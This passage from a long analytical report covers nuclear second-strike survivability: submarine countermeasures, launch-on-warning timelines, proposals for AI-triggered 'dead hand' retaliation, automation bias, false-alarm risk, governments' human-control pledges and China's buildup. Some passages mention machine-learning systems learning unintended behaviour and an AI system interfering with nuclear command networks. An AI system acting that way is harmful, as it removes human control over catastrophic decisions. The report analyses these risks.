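The quickest response is to send more of the existing boats to sea. The Pentagon's early target for running each Columbia-class submarine was about $110 million a year in 2010 prices. Extra patrols add only part of that cost, mostly for crews, supplies and repairs. But how fast crews can recover and dockyards can work limits the number of extra patrols. Skipping maintenance would make the submarines easier to detect, because worn machinery is noisier.

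Building another submarine is one of the slowest and most expensive countermeasures. The US Navy's 2025 budget put the cost of 12 Columbia-class boats at about $126 billion, or $10.5 billion each. According to Baird Maritime's *Nuclear-armed submarines and US defence strategy*, the Navy won't have all 12 until the early 2040s. New designs can be quieter, but Stefanick expects only small improvements, because once a submarine is quiet enough, ocean noise hides it.

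Longer-range missiles make a submarine harder to find by giving it more water to hide in. In the earlier example, if the patrol area doubled, the attacker would need twice as many vessels to search it in the same time. If each vessel were a $100 million drone, the extra 100 would cost $10 billion, about as much as one Columbia-class submarine. The defender might pay much less than that for the missiles if it had already developed them for other reasons.

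Longer-range missiles can also let submarines stay close to home, as Soviet submarines did, in a "bastion" that the defender protects with ships, aircraft and seabed sensors. The defender can use these to search for any attack submarine that enters. Suppose an attack submarine has a 10 percent chance each day of finding a missile submarine in the bastion, while the defender has a 30 percent chance each day of finding the attack submarine. The odds are about three to one that the defender finds the attack submarine before it finds a missile submarine. A missile submarine can also lead any pursuer past friendly sensors, a tactic that Cold War analysts called "delousing".

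Protecting a bastion is cheap if the ships and aircraft already exist, but those guarding it can't do other work. Mines and fixed sensors could free some of them. Stefanick expects such technology to help defenders more than attackers because it is easier to install and maintain close to home.

Noise decoys are probably cheap as well. Winter-Levy suggests playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. As with dummy launchers, the decoys have to be realistic. If they don't move and sound like a real submarine, the attacker will learn to ignore them.

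Extra patrols, decoys and some bastion defences are therefore cheap countermeasures, but new submarines are not. A country that already has a missile submarine fleet can take many of these measures quickly, while one without would have to spend many billions and wait perhaps a decade before its first patrol.

### Can China's submarines survive?

China already has a fleet, but its submarines are noisier than American ones and have less room to hide. In 2009, the US Office of Naval Intelligence judged the Type 094 easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, which were about as detectable as the American Los Angeles class. A Chinese source from the early 2000s claimed the Type 094 was as quiet as the Los Angeles class, though not as quiet as American missile submarines.

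More recent evidence suggests that China's submarines have improved. Stefanick cites Chinese sources who say that the newer Type 094A is quieter, and American experts who wrote in 2023 that China was "on the verge of producing world-class nuclear-powered submarines". In 2018 James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress that Chinese missile submarines were quiet enough that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them when a crisis began. He was warning about China's naval expansion, so he had little reason to play down its submarines. None of these sources gives a current, independent measurement, but together they suggest that China's boats are harder to find than the 2009 estimate implies.

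China also patrols much more than it used to. In November 2022 the Pentagon reported that China's six Type 094 submarines were conducting near-continuous patrols. If two of the six were in overhaul and the others spent half their time at sea, two would be out on average. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of finding each submarine would find both 81 percent of the time, but if the chance were 50 percent, it would find both 25 percent of the time.

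Geography makes China's missile submarines easier to find. Stefanick says they probably operate in the South China Sea and Yellow Sea, and perhaps in parts of the East China Sea and the very shallow Bohai Gulf. Submarines in the northern waters would mostly have to pass through the Miyako Strait to reach the open Pacific. The strait is about 250 kilometres wide, and the United States and Japan have sensors there. China's newer JL-3 missile reduces the need to leave, because it can reach parts of the continental United States from waters near China. But the northern waters closest to the United States are shallow, so submarines there can't go deep to escape radar and lasers.

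The greatest danger is probably an American attack submarine that waits outside a Chinese base and follows a missile submarine as it leaves. China can try to find the waiting submarine or expose it by delousing, in which friendly forces check whether the missile submarine is being followed. The United States also had only 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. They were divided about evenly between the Atlantic and the Pacific, and in a war over Taiwan, for instance, the Navy would want them for many other tasks.

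Sanchez concludes that new technology poses no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive today. This is less reassuring for China, because its submarines may already be vulnerable to older methods. On the available evidence, an American president couldn't be sure of finding every Chinese submarine at sea, though Chinese leaders would have to accept that any particular one might be lost in a long crisis. A conventional war would make them more anxious, because American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines might also threaten or sink missile submarines nearby. China could respond by sending more missile submarines to sea before the fighting started, but Washington might misread that, just as it might misread the dispersal of mobile launchers.

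## Faster warning and automated retaliation as the other response

Under a launch-on-warning policy, a state fires its missiles before the attacker's warheads land, so the missiles don't have to survive the strike. In the earlier example of 320 silos, an attack with two warheads per silo leaves about three missiles, but all 320 could escape if the defender launched in time. A state that already has warning satellites and radars can adopt this policy for far less than new silos or submarines would cost.

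The defender benefits even if it might not manage to launch in time. If *q* is the chance that the warning arrives and the order gets through, the average number of missiles it can still use is

$$E = 320q + 3.2(1-q)$$

With *q* at only 10 percent, that comes to about 35 missiles. An attacker therefore has to take launch on warning seriously even if it doubts the system would work. A government can get some of this deterrence just by leaving its rival unsure whether it would wait for the warheads to land. But if it does plan to launch early, its leaders must decide before any explosion confirms the attack.

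### How many minutes are left for the decision

A long-range missile gives the victim about 30 minutes, but a submarine can fire from much closer. Ignoring the curvature of the Earth and the time the motor burns, a missile on the most efficient path takes

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{g}}$$

where *d* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. From 1,800 kilometres away, that is 606 seconds, or about ten minutes.

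The leader has only part of that time to decide. Sensors have to detect the launch, officers have to assess the warning and reach the leader, and the order then has to reach the crews early enough for the missiles to launch before the attack arrives. Governments don't publish exact times for these steps, so every figure in the table except the flight times is an assumption.

| Minutes | Long-range missile | Missile from a nearby submarine |
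|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 10 |
| Detecting the launch | 2 | 2 |
| Assessing the warning and reaching the leader | 4 | 4 |
| Sending and checking the order | 2 | 2 |
| Launching the missiles | 3 | 3 |
| Left for the decision | 19 | −1 |

A leader with nineteen minutes can confer with advisers and get a second radar report, but cannot wait for the first explosion. If the missiles come from the nearby submarine, the deadline for giving the order passes a minute before the leader hears of the attack.

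If AI cut the assessment from four minutes to one, the leader would have two minutes to decide in the submarine case and 22 in the other. The software therefore helps most against the submarine, where the leader would otherwise have no time to decide. But the defender could gain more time by putting its silos farther inland. By the same formula, a missile needs about 14 minutes to reach a silo 3,500 kilometres away, so the extra distance adds four minutes while the software adds three. Moving the silos wouldn't give more time to a leader who lives in a coastal capital, though, and a leader who expects to be dead within ten minutes may consider predelegation.

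Hurry also affects the quality of the decision. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that people under time pressure rely more on quick, intuitive thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, and less on slow, deliberate reasoning.

Leaders can run short of time even when no missile is in flight. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that US and Chinese experts warn an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network. Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Faster missile warning wouldn't help much, because they would need to find out who was responsible for the interference.

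These deadlines apply only to weapons that the defender expects to lose. A government with missiles on hidden trucks or submarines can let the deadline pass and still retaliate the next day.

### From sorting data to firing missiles

A state can speed up its response in several ways, most of which leave the launch decision with a person. The table lists them roughly by how much control the national leader gives up.

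| Arrangement | What the machine does | Who decides to launch | Does a machine have control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sorts sensor data | Discards false tracks and flags likely missiles | The leader | No |
| AI recommends | Rates the warning and proposes responses | The leader | No, if the leader can realistically refuse |
| Launch on warning | Possibly nothing beyond ordinary sensor processing | The leader, before the warheads land | No, if the leader can realistically refuse |
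| Predelegation | Possibly nothing | Officers whom the leader has authorised in advance | No |
| Machine-triggered retaliation | Fires when it detects conditions that people programmed earlier | Nobody at the time | Yes |

A state doesn't have to adopt these arrangements in order. China's early-warning counterstrike doesn't require an AI that recommends launching. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system automated much of the process but passed the final decision to officers.

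Automating a step after the launch decision doesn't delegate the decision itself. In the American Emergency Action Message system, a person had to start the process, and the system then automatically sent the launch order to commanders in the field. Horowitz and colleagues consider this kind of automation useful because it can get orders through when communications are damaged. If it also shortens transmission, the leader has more time to decide.

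Predelegation and machine-triggered retaliation would both let a state retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Most governments would presumably trust an officer over a program, but some might not. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup could automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Its reason for automating would have little to do with an enemy's counterforce capability.

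The value and danger of automated retaliation depend on what triggers it. If a system fires only after nuclear explosions on the state's territory and a loss of contact with its leaders, a false radar track can't set it off. But by then the attack has destroyed most of the vulnerable missiles, so the system can fire only what is left. It protects the state's ability to retaliate if it loses its leaders, but silos, trucks and submarines still have to protect the missiles. Only a system that fires on warning could launch the vulnerable missiles before they are destroyed and so replace these physical countermeasures, but this is the most dangerous form of automation because it acts on the least certain evidence.

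### When the human decision becomes empty

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment and to stop looking for its mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found it in the monitoring experiments described earlier, which used an ordinary task and a reliable aid. In a nuclear crisis, people would have less time and much more reason to fear ignoring a correct warning.

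The bias can begin with the data. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it mostly information that fitted their belief in American aggressiveness, and its output was biased in the same direction. Officials who trusted the program were therefore treating their own suspicions as independent evidence. The biased output contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

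A machine can also influence a decision by narrowing the choices. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that commanders under pressure may receive an algorithm-generated menu of responses that leaves out more creative ones. If the menu lists only a large strike and a small one, the leader may not think of phoning the other government.

Launch on warning becomes delegation in practice when the person deciding has only the machine's conclusion and no time to check it. In the example of the nearby submarine, a leader who has two minutes and a message reporting a 99 percent chance of attack could formally say no. But if every screen in the command centre draws on the same software, a second officer would give the same answer. In the long-range case, the leader would have 22 minutes after the same message, enough to consult a radar crew that works separately or to ask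 whether anything else suggests a war.

Too little trust in a technology can also cause mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes "trust gaps", periods in which a technology works better than its users believe. An officer who had seen many false alarms might dismiss a warning of a real attack, which would be fatal for a force that depended entirely on launching in time.

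### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known argument for automating retaliation is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published in War on the Rocks in 2019 by the American defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise it, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave much less time to respond to a first strike. An attacker might then destroy the command network before anyone could order retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin conclude that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

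An attack on the leadership could prevent retaliation even if many weapons survived. But the weapons cited as reasons for automation don't all support the case equally well. A stealthy cruise missile is dangerous because sensors may not detect it, and in that case an automatic system that relies on those sensors won't react either. A system that waited for explosions would react, but it would need surviving weapons and a way to send them orders. The United States already has submarines at sea and aircraft that can send orders to them. Adding more aircraft and radio links would reduce the risk without giving a machine authority to launch.

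Even scholars who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces tend not to support automated launch. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could improve early warning and help verify arms control but insist that accountable humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control, because false data could fool it and it could learn to behave in ways its designers hadn't intended.

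An automated system would also be a very valuable target for hackers, who might try to trigger or prevent a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who learned of a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command network chose to exploit it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that had such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Disconnecting a launch system from the internet wouldn't fully solve the problem, since Stuxnet damaged an Iranian nuclear plant that had no such connection.

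A machine that must retaliate also takes away a leader's option to wait or negotiate, but some deterrence theorists consider this its main advantage.

### Are automated threats more believable?

A threat of nuclear war against a nuclear-armed state can be hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Thomas Schelling, an American strategist, compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. By the same logic, a leader might make a nuclear threat more convincing by handing the launch decision to a machine.

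Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did. In one variant Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack.

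In the two experiments with the public, each person saw only one variant of the nuclear threat. The text of the first survey, of 800 people in September 2023, explicitly stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, omitted that sentence to make the test harder. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read both variants in random order, with the second survey's softer wording. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the threat under Putin's control.

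| Response | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Opposition to crossing Putin's line | Higher | Higher, but not significant | Higher, with support for crossing it about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

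Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to the MPs, who put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated. Yet the MPs were somewhat more willing to back down from the automated threat, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. With only 117 participants, the difference may also be less reliable than it looks.

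Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. In the first survey, 35 percent of participants thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit nuclear threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. A leader could therefore get most of the benefit from an explicit threat while keeping control of the decision to retaliate. Explicit threats also made the public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons, so a state that makes them may face a better-armed rival.

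The experiments concern an aggressor's threats to keep what it has seized, which are harder to make believable than a promise to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A defender that has just lost ninety missiles and several cities has an obvious motive to fire the other ten, so it has less need of a machine to make its threat convincing. Participants were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, while a real rival might suspect a bluff. The findings give governments a reason to consider automated threats, but they provide little support for automation as an answer to counterforce.

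The perceived risk of accidents could even help a leader who wants to frighten an opponent into backing down. The surveys couldn't measure the actual risk.

### The price in false alarms

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system Oko signaled that American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. If he had passed on the warning, Soviet leaders might still have doubted it, but an automated system set to fire on Oko's signal would have launched.

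Petrov's decision was also reasonable given the odds. Suppose a warning system produces a false alarm once every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000. Even if the system never misses a real attack, only about 1 percent of its alarms will be real. If AI reduced false alarms to one a century, that share would rise only to about 9 percent.

An alarm is more likely to be real in a severe crisis. If the chance of an attack in a particular week were 1 percent, an alarm from the older system that week would be real about 84 percent of the time, but launching on it would still mean a one-in-six chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A person who follows the news can take the crisis into account, unlike software that looks only at sensor data.

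The yearly chance of a wrongful launch is roughly the number of false alarms per year multiplied by the share that people fail to reject. With one false alarm every ten years and people who reject 99 out of 100, it is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

or 0.1 percent a year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one wrongful launch is

$$1 - 0.999^{30} \approx 0.03$$

or about 3 percent. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states ran the same risk independently, the total would be about 24 percent. And if a wrongful launch led to a war that killed 100 million people, a 0.1 percent yearly chance in just one country would amount to 100,000 expected deaths a year. That cost doesn't appear in any comparison between the price of software and the price of submarines.

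Better software doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. If AI cut false alarms to one a century but people trusted it so much that they rejected only 90 percent of those alarms, the yearly chance of a wrongful launch would still be 0.1 percent, because the decline in human scepticism would offset the improvement in the software. If nobody checked the alarms, the chance would be 1 percent a year, or 26 percent over 30 years.

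To match the original 0.1 percent, a machine acting alone could produce no more than one false alarm in 1,000 years. Engineers could not confirm that rate from experience, because they would need about 3,000 years without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident of it. They could run millions of simulated attacks instead, but the simulations would contain only the kinds of error somebody had thought to include.

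Machines can also react to one another faster than people can intervene. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading erased roughly $1 trillion from the value of the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, nobody could fully undo the use of even one nuclear weapon.

Countermeasures make it less dangerous to disbelieve an alarm. Officers in a state with 30 well-hidden missiles can reject a doubtful warning because the state can still retaliate if the alarm turns out to be real, whereas a state whose missiles would all be destroyed loses its ability to retaliate if it wrongly rejects one. Survivable weapons therefore make early-warning software safer, because people have less reason to act on its mistakes.

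### What governments have promised

The promises made so far mostly concern the launch decision. Besides the "human in the loop" pledge of 2022 and the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi Jinping, the United States has a law, the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, that makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Britain and France have also committed to human control. India told a United Nations debate in October 2026 that humans should take the decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Russia has been more ambiguous, and a North Korean law of 2022 provides for automatic retaliation if an attack endangers the command system.

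Governments have been much less willing to accept wider or firmer rules. In its 2025 session, the United Nations General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of them had already promised human control over launch decisions, and may have objected to the broader wording, which covers whole command systems.

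Donald Trump and Xi appeared to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, which would cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces as well as nuclear launches. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

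The declaration on nuclear risks by Trump, Xi and Putin set no timetable for talks, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Separate United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended the same month with only an agreement to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. US Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in military uses of AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

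None of these commitments specifies how much a person has to do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments haven't said which operations count as major, how much human participation is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance. A leader who approved a machine's recommendation after two minutes could formally satisfy every commitment.

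Early warning is the most important omission. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute cites Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who notes that governments often leave unclear whether a "human in the loop" must also assess the warning information behind a nuclear decision. A person could control the final order while software determined almost everything that person knew about the attack. The American command network alone has an estimated 250 or more systems with different levels of automation.

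Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits and automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to escalation. He also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would probably do the most good, because it would give people time to question a warning. But a government will accept it only if it expects enough of its weapons to survive.

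Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that cooperation may be easier on AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear or AI questions. A shared interest in avoiding accidental war makes that plausible. But checking compliance would be much harder than counting missiles, because a satellite can photograph a new silo but can't show whether the software in a command centre only advises an officer or can launch the missile by itself.

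## China's nuclear buildup since 2020

For more than half a century, China kept one of the smallest arsenals among the recognised nuclear powers and relied on its enemies being unable to find every missile. Since 2020 it has added silos, mobile launchers, submarine patrols and a warning system at nearly the same time. This makes China the most useful recent example of a state that doubts its second-strike capability and has the money to strengthen it. The Chinese government has never published the size of its arsenal, so nearly every figure for its forces is an outside estimate.

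### What China has built

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it now has about 620. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s, so by its count the arsenal has roughly tripled rather than doubled.

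| Part of the force | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 290 (2019) | 620 (2026) |
| Silos in the three new fields | 0 (start of 2020) | 320, with some work unfinished |
| Silos for the older DF-5 missile | 18 | 48 once complete |
| Launchers for the intermediate-range DF-26 | 18 (2018) | 300, most of them probably for conventional missiles |

Work on the three silo fields began in March 2020 in China's northern deserts. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90. Researchers outside government found the fields in commercial satellite images and revealed them in 2021. The silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker needs a separate warhead for each. China is also digging 30 silos in the mountains farther east for the DF-5, a large liquid-fuelled missile. One version of the DF-5 can carry up to five warheads.

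It is less clear how many silos hold missiles. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos with solid-fuel missiles of the DF-31 class, which can launch quickly. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may be relying on spies or intercepted messages. The Pentagon also counts 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, which would leave at least 150 launchers empty.

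Some of the finished silos may not have worked. American intelligence agencies found in early 2024 that corruption in the missile force and its suppliers had produced silo lids that didn't open properly. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to shelter crews repairing or replacing the lids.

China's mobile missile force has also grown, but it has drawn less attention. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has 24 launchers for the DF-31A, seven brigades with the DF-31AG, whose launcher handles better off-road, and about 28 launchers for the larger DF-41. If each DF-31AG brigade has 12 launchers, that makes about 136 mobile launchers whose missiles can reach the United States. The DF-26 can't reach that far, but it can hit the American bases on Guam with either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China may have assigned about 100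 nuclear warheads to it.

The Pentagon says China's six Type 094 submarines have patrolled near-continuously since 2021, which still allows for gaps. On 8 March 2026, satellite pictures showed four of them at their base on Hainan Island and the other two at a shipyard in the north, so an attacker wouldn't have had to search the sea for them. In July China fired a submarine missile to its full range of about 7,200 kilometres for the first time. The longer-range JL-3, which is replacing it, still can't reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, where the submarines are based. China also has perhaps 20 bombers that can launch a nuclear ballistic missile, but they can't fly far enough to threaten the American mainland.

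China stores nearly all of its warheads away from its missiles. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* cites an estimate by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, that China has deployed only about 34 warheads, while the United States and Russia have each deployed roughly 1,800.

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its December 2025 report, still the latest in mid-November 2026, repeats that projection but notes that production slowed in 2024. SIPRI estimates that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. To go from 620 at the start of 2026 to 1,000 at the end of 2030, China would have to add 76 a year, nearly four times as many. That pace is possible, since the Pentagon's own figures imply that China added about 100 a year between 2020 and 2024. But American forecasts of Chinese warheads have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense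 Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 by 1994, but the Pentagon's count was still in the low 200s in 2020. The Pentagon has also stopped repeating its 2022 projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035.

A shortage of nuclear material could also limit the growth. According to Kristensen and colleagues, China's stocks of about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium may be enough for roughly 1,000 warheads, but another 1,000 by 2035 would require new production. China is building two reactors that could supply plutonium, though it says they are for civilian use. Zhang thinks nuclear material is a weaker constraint than many analysts assume.

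### Why China is building

Fear of an American first strike is the best-supported explanation for the buildup. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that China's leaders have always sized their force against the country they considered their main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped expanding its force and making nuclear material, even though it could hardly have retaliated against the United States, then almost an ally. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary. Zhang writes that Chinese leaders set the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16, because they feared that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave the old force unable to retaliate.

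The location of the silo fields supports this account. They lie farther inland than nearly all of China's other intercontinental missile bases and are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. An attacker would therefore have to use nuclear weapons against them, which matters to a government that worries about losing its deterrent in the first weeks of a conventional war.

Fear alone doesn't explain the timing, because Chinese experts had worried about American missile defences and precision weapons for decades while consistently favouring gradual modernisation (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). China's top leaders appeared to hold back from a massive buildup because they had other priorities and saw no immediate external threat. The leaders' judgment must therefore have changed, whether or not the technology did. Zhang attributes the shift in judgment to the change of enemy, while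 Carnegie also points to China's growing disputes with Western countries.

According to CSIS, silos are also a poor choice for a state that mainly wants its missiles to survive. Li and Wu's calculations suggested that extra warheads would add little to the number that survived an American strike. But silos are quick to build, and CSIS suggests Beijing may hope that a large silo force will temporarily make up for weaknesses that take longer to fix, such as noisy submarines.

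Other analysts think China wants status and political leverage. On this view, Chinese leaders believe a great power should have a large arsenal and that Washington will treat a better-armed China more carefully in every dispute, regardless of how many of its missiles would survive an attack. Kristensen and colleagues include national prestige among several probable motives. Tong Zhao, in a report for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), asks whether China is still committed to its traditional, limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States. Reasons for doubt include the size of the expansion, a growing interest in launching under attack, and China's declared ambition to build a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system".

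China's public behaviour only partly fits the status explanation. China displayed several new nuclear missiles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but it has barely acknowledged that the silo fields exist. A government that built the fields for prestige would have little reason to keep quiet about them, although it may have expected American satellites to reveal them.

Some American officials say that China wants to match the United States. In *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021), the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, described China as on course to become a nuclear peer in "qualitative terms", meaning that it would have varied, reliable and survivable weapons. But a state that feared a first strike would want the same kind of weapons, so they aren't evidence that China seeks parity. The number of warheads isn't evidence of that either, since even 1,500 would be less than half of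 the current American stockpile.

Nuclear weapons could also give China cover for a conventional war. If the United States couldn't destroy China's long-range missiles, it would have to be more careful about threatening nuclear strikes during a war over Taiwan, and China could fight with less fear of escalation. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 warned that a larger arsenal could give Beijing new ways to coerce its neighbours. The DF-26 is the best evidence for this explanation, because it threatens bases in the region and the Pentagon thinks it would suit a warhead of less than ten kilotons. The silos are weaker evidence, because they could discourage American escalation whether China had started the war or tried to avoid it.

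There is very little public evidence on whether the armed forces and the arms industry pushed for the programme, though both stood to gain from it. The 2015–16 reforms turned China's missile corps into a full military service, the Rocket Force, and CNN reported in 2025 that sites connected to missile production and the Rocket Force had expanded by 21 million square feet since early 2020. The faulty lids suggest that some people made money dishonestly. In July 2023 Xi replaced the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar with generals from the navy and air force, but the buildup continued, so it doesn't seem to have depended on the two men he removed.

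Most of these motives could have operated together, and a photograph of a silo is consistent with all of them, but the motives lead to different forecasts. If Zhang is right, China should slow down once its leaders are confident they can strike back, and how soon that happens will depend heavily on what missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. If status is the main motive, China should continue towards American numbers even after its second strike is secure. The slower production since 2024 fits Zhang's account slightly better, but faulty silos, purges or a plutonium shortage could also have caused it.

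### Did AI cause the buildup?

AI probably had little to do with the original decision. If Zhang's dates are right, Chinese leaders decided the size of the new force about four years before construction began, and construction began more than two years before ChatGPT's release. The fears Carnegie described in 2021 were about missile defence and precise conventional weapons.

AI has since become a prominent worry. In November 2026 Chris Buckley of the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies. According to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), he found that Chinese researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision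 process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

Such a cut would shrink the area an attacker must cover to hit a mobile launcher. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour, the Americans take 30 minutes to decide and the missile flies for 30 more. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 60 kilometres of where it was seen. If the decision takes 90 seconds, that distance falls to 31.5 kilometres and the area shrinks by almost three-quarters. If the decision took only 15 minutes before the cut, the area shrinks by about half. This would be a real loss for the defender, but the launcher would still have half an hour to get away while the missile was in flight.

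A president would also make the main decision on a nuclear first strike beforehand, rather than approve it one launcher at a time, and after that the delay would depend on tracking and retargeting. The 90 seconds are therefore more worrying if American aircraft or drones are already nearby with conventional weapons. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, says in World Journal's *紐時：美AI強權恐衝擊中核武戰略 解放軍核彈頭危險了* that China has a similar fear, that AI will let the United States quickly hit weapons as they come out of hiding or begin to move.

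These studies are evidence of what Chinese researchers fear, and the 90-second figure comes from a scenario, not a measurement. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the studies don't show AI can already find Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and that the newspaper's investigation contains no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers may also exaggerate a foreign threat to win attention or money. Still, so many of them name the same danger that their concern has probably reached the people who plan China's forces.

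If so, AI could make the buildup larger or longer even though it didn't start it. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the fear may make China less willing to limit its arsenal. The fear also gives China a reason to keep its silos, because better searching mainly threatens weapons that survive by hiding. Even if American software could track every missile truck, attacking a silo field would still take hundreds of warheads. But silo missiles are likely to survive an attack only if China launches them before the warheads land, so the fear also gives China a reason to invest in early warning.

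### How many missiles would survive?

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test how well China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, its ability to retaliate was "far from assured". Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low. China didn't need to know that its missiles would survive, as long as no enemy could be confident of destroying them all. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls this principle "first strike uncertainty". The enemy's uncertainty has to be high enough to deter an attack, but no one can calculate how high that is.

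CSIS reused Wu's model to estimate what an American strike would do to China's forces in 2025 and 2035. It treats each part of the force separately:

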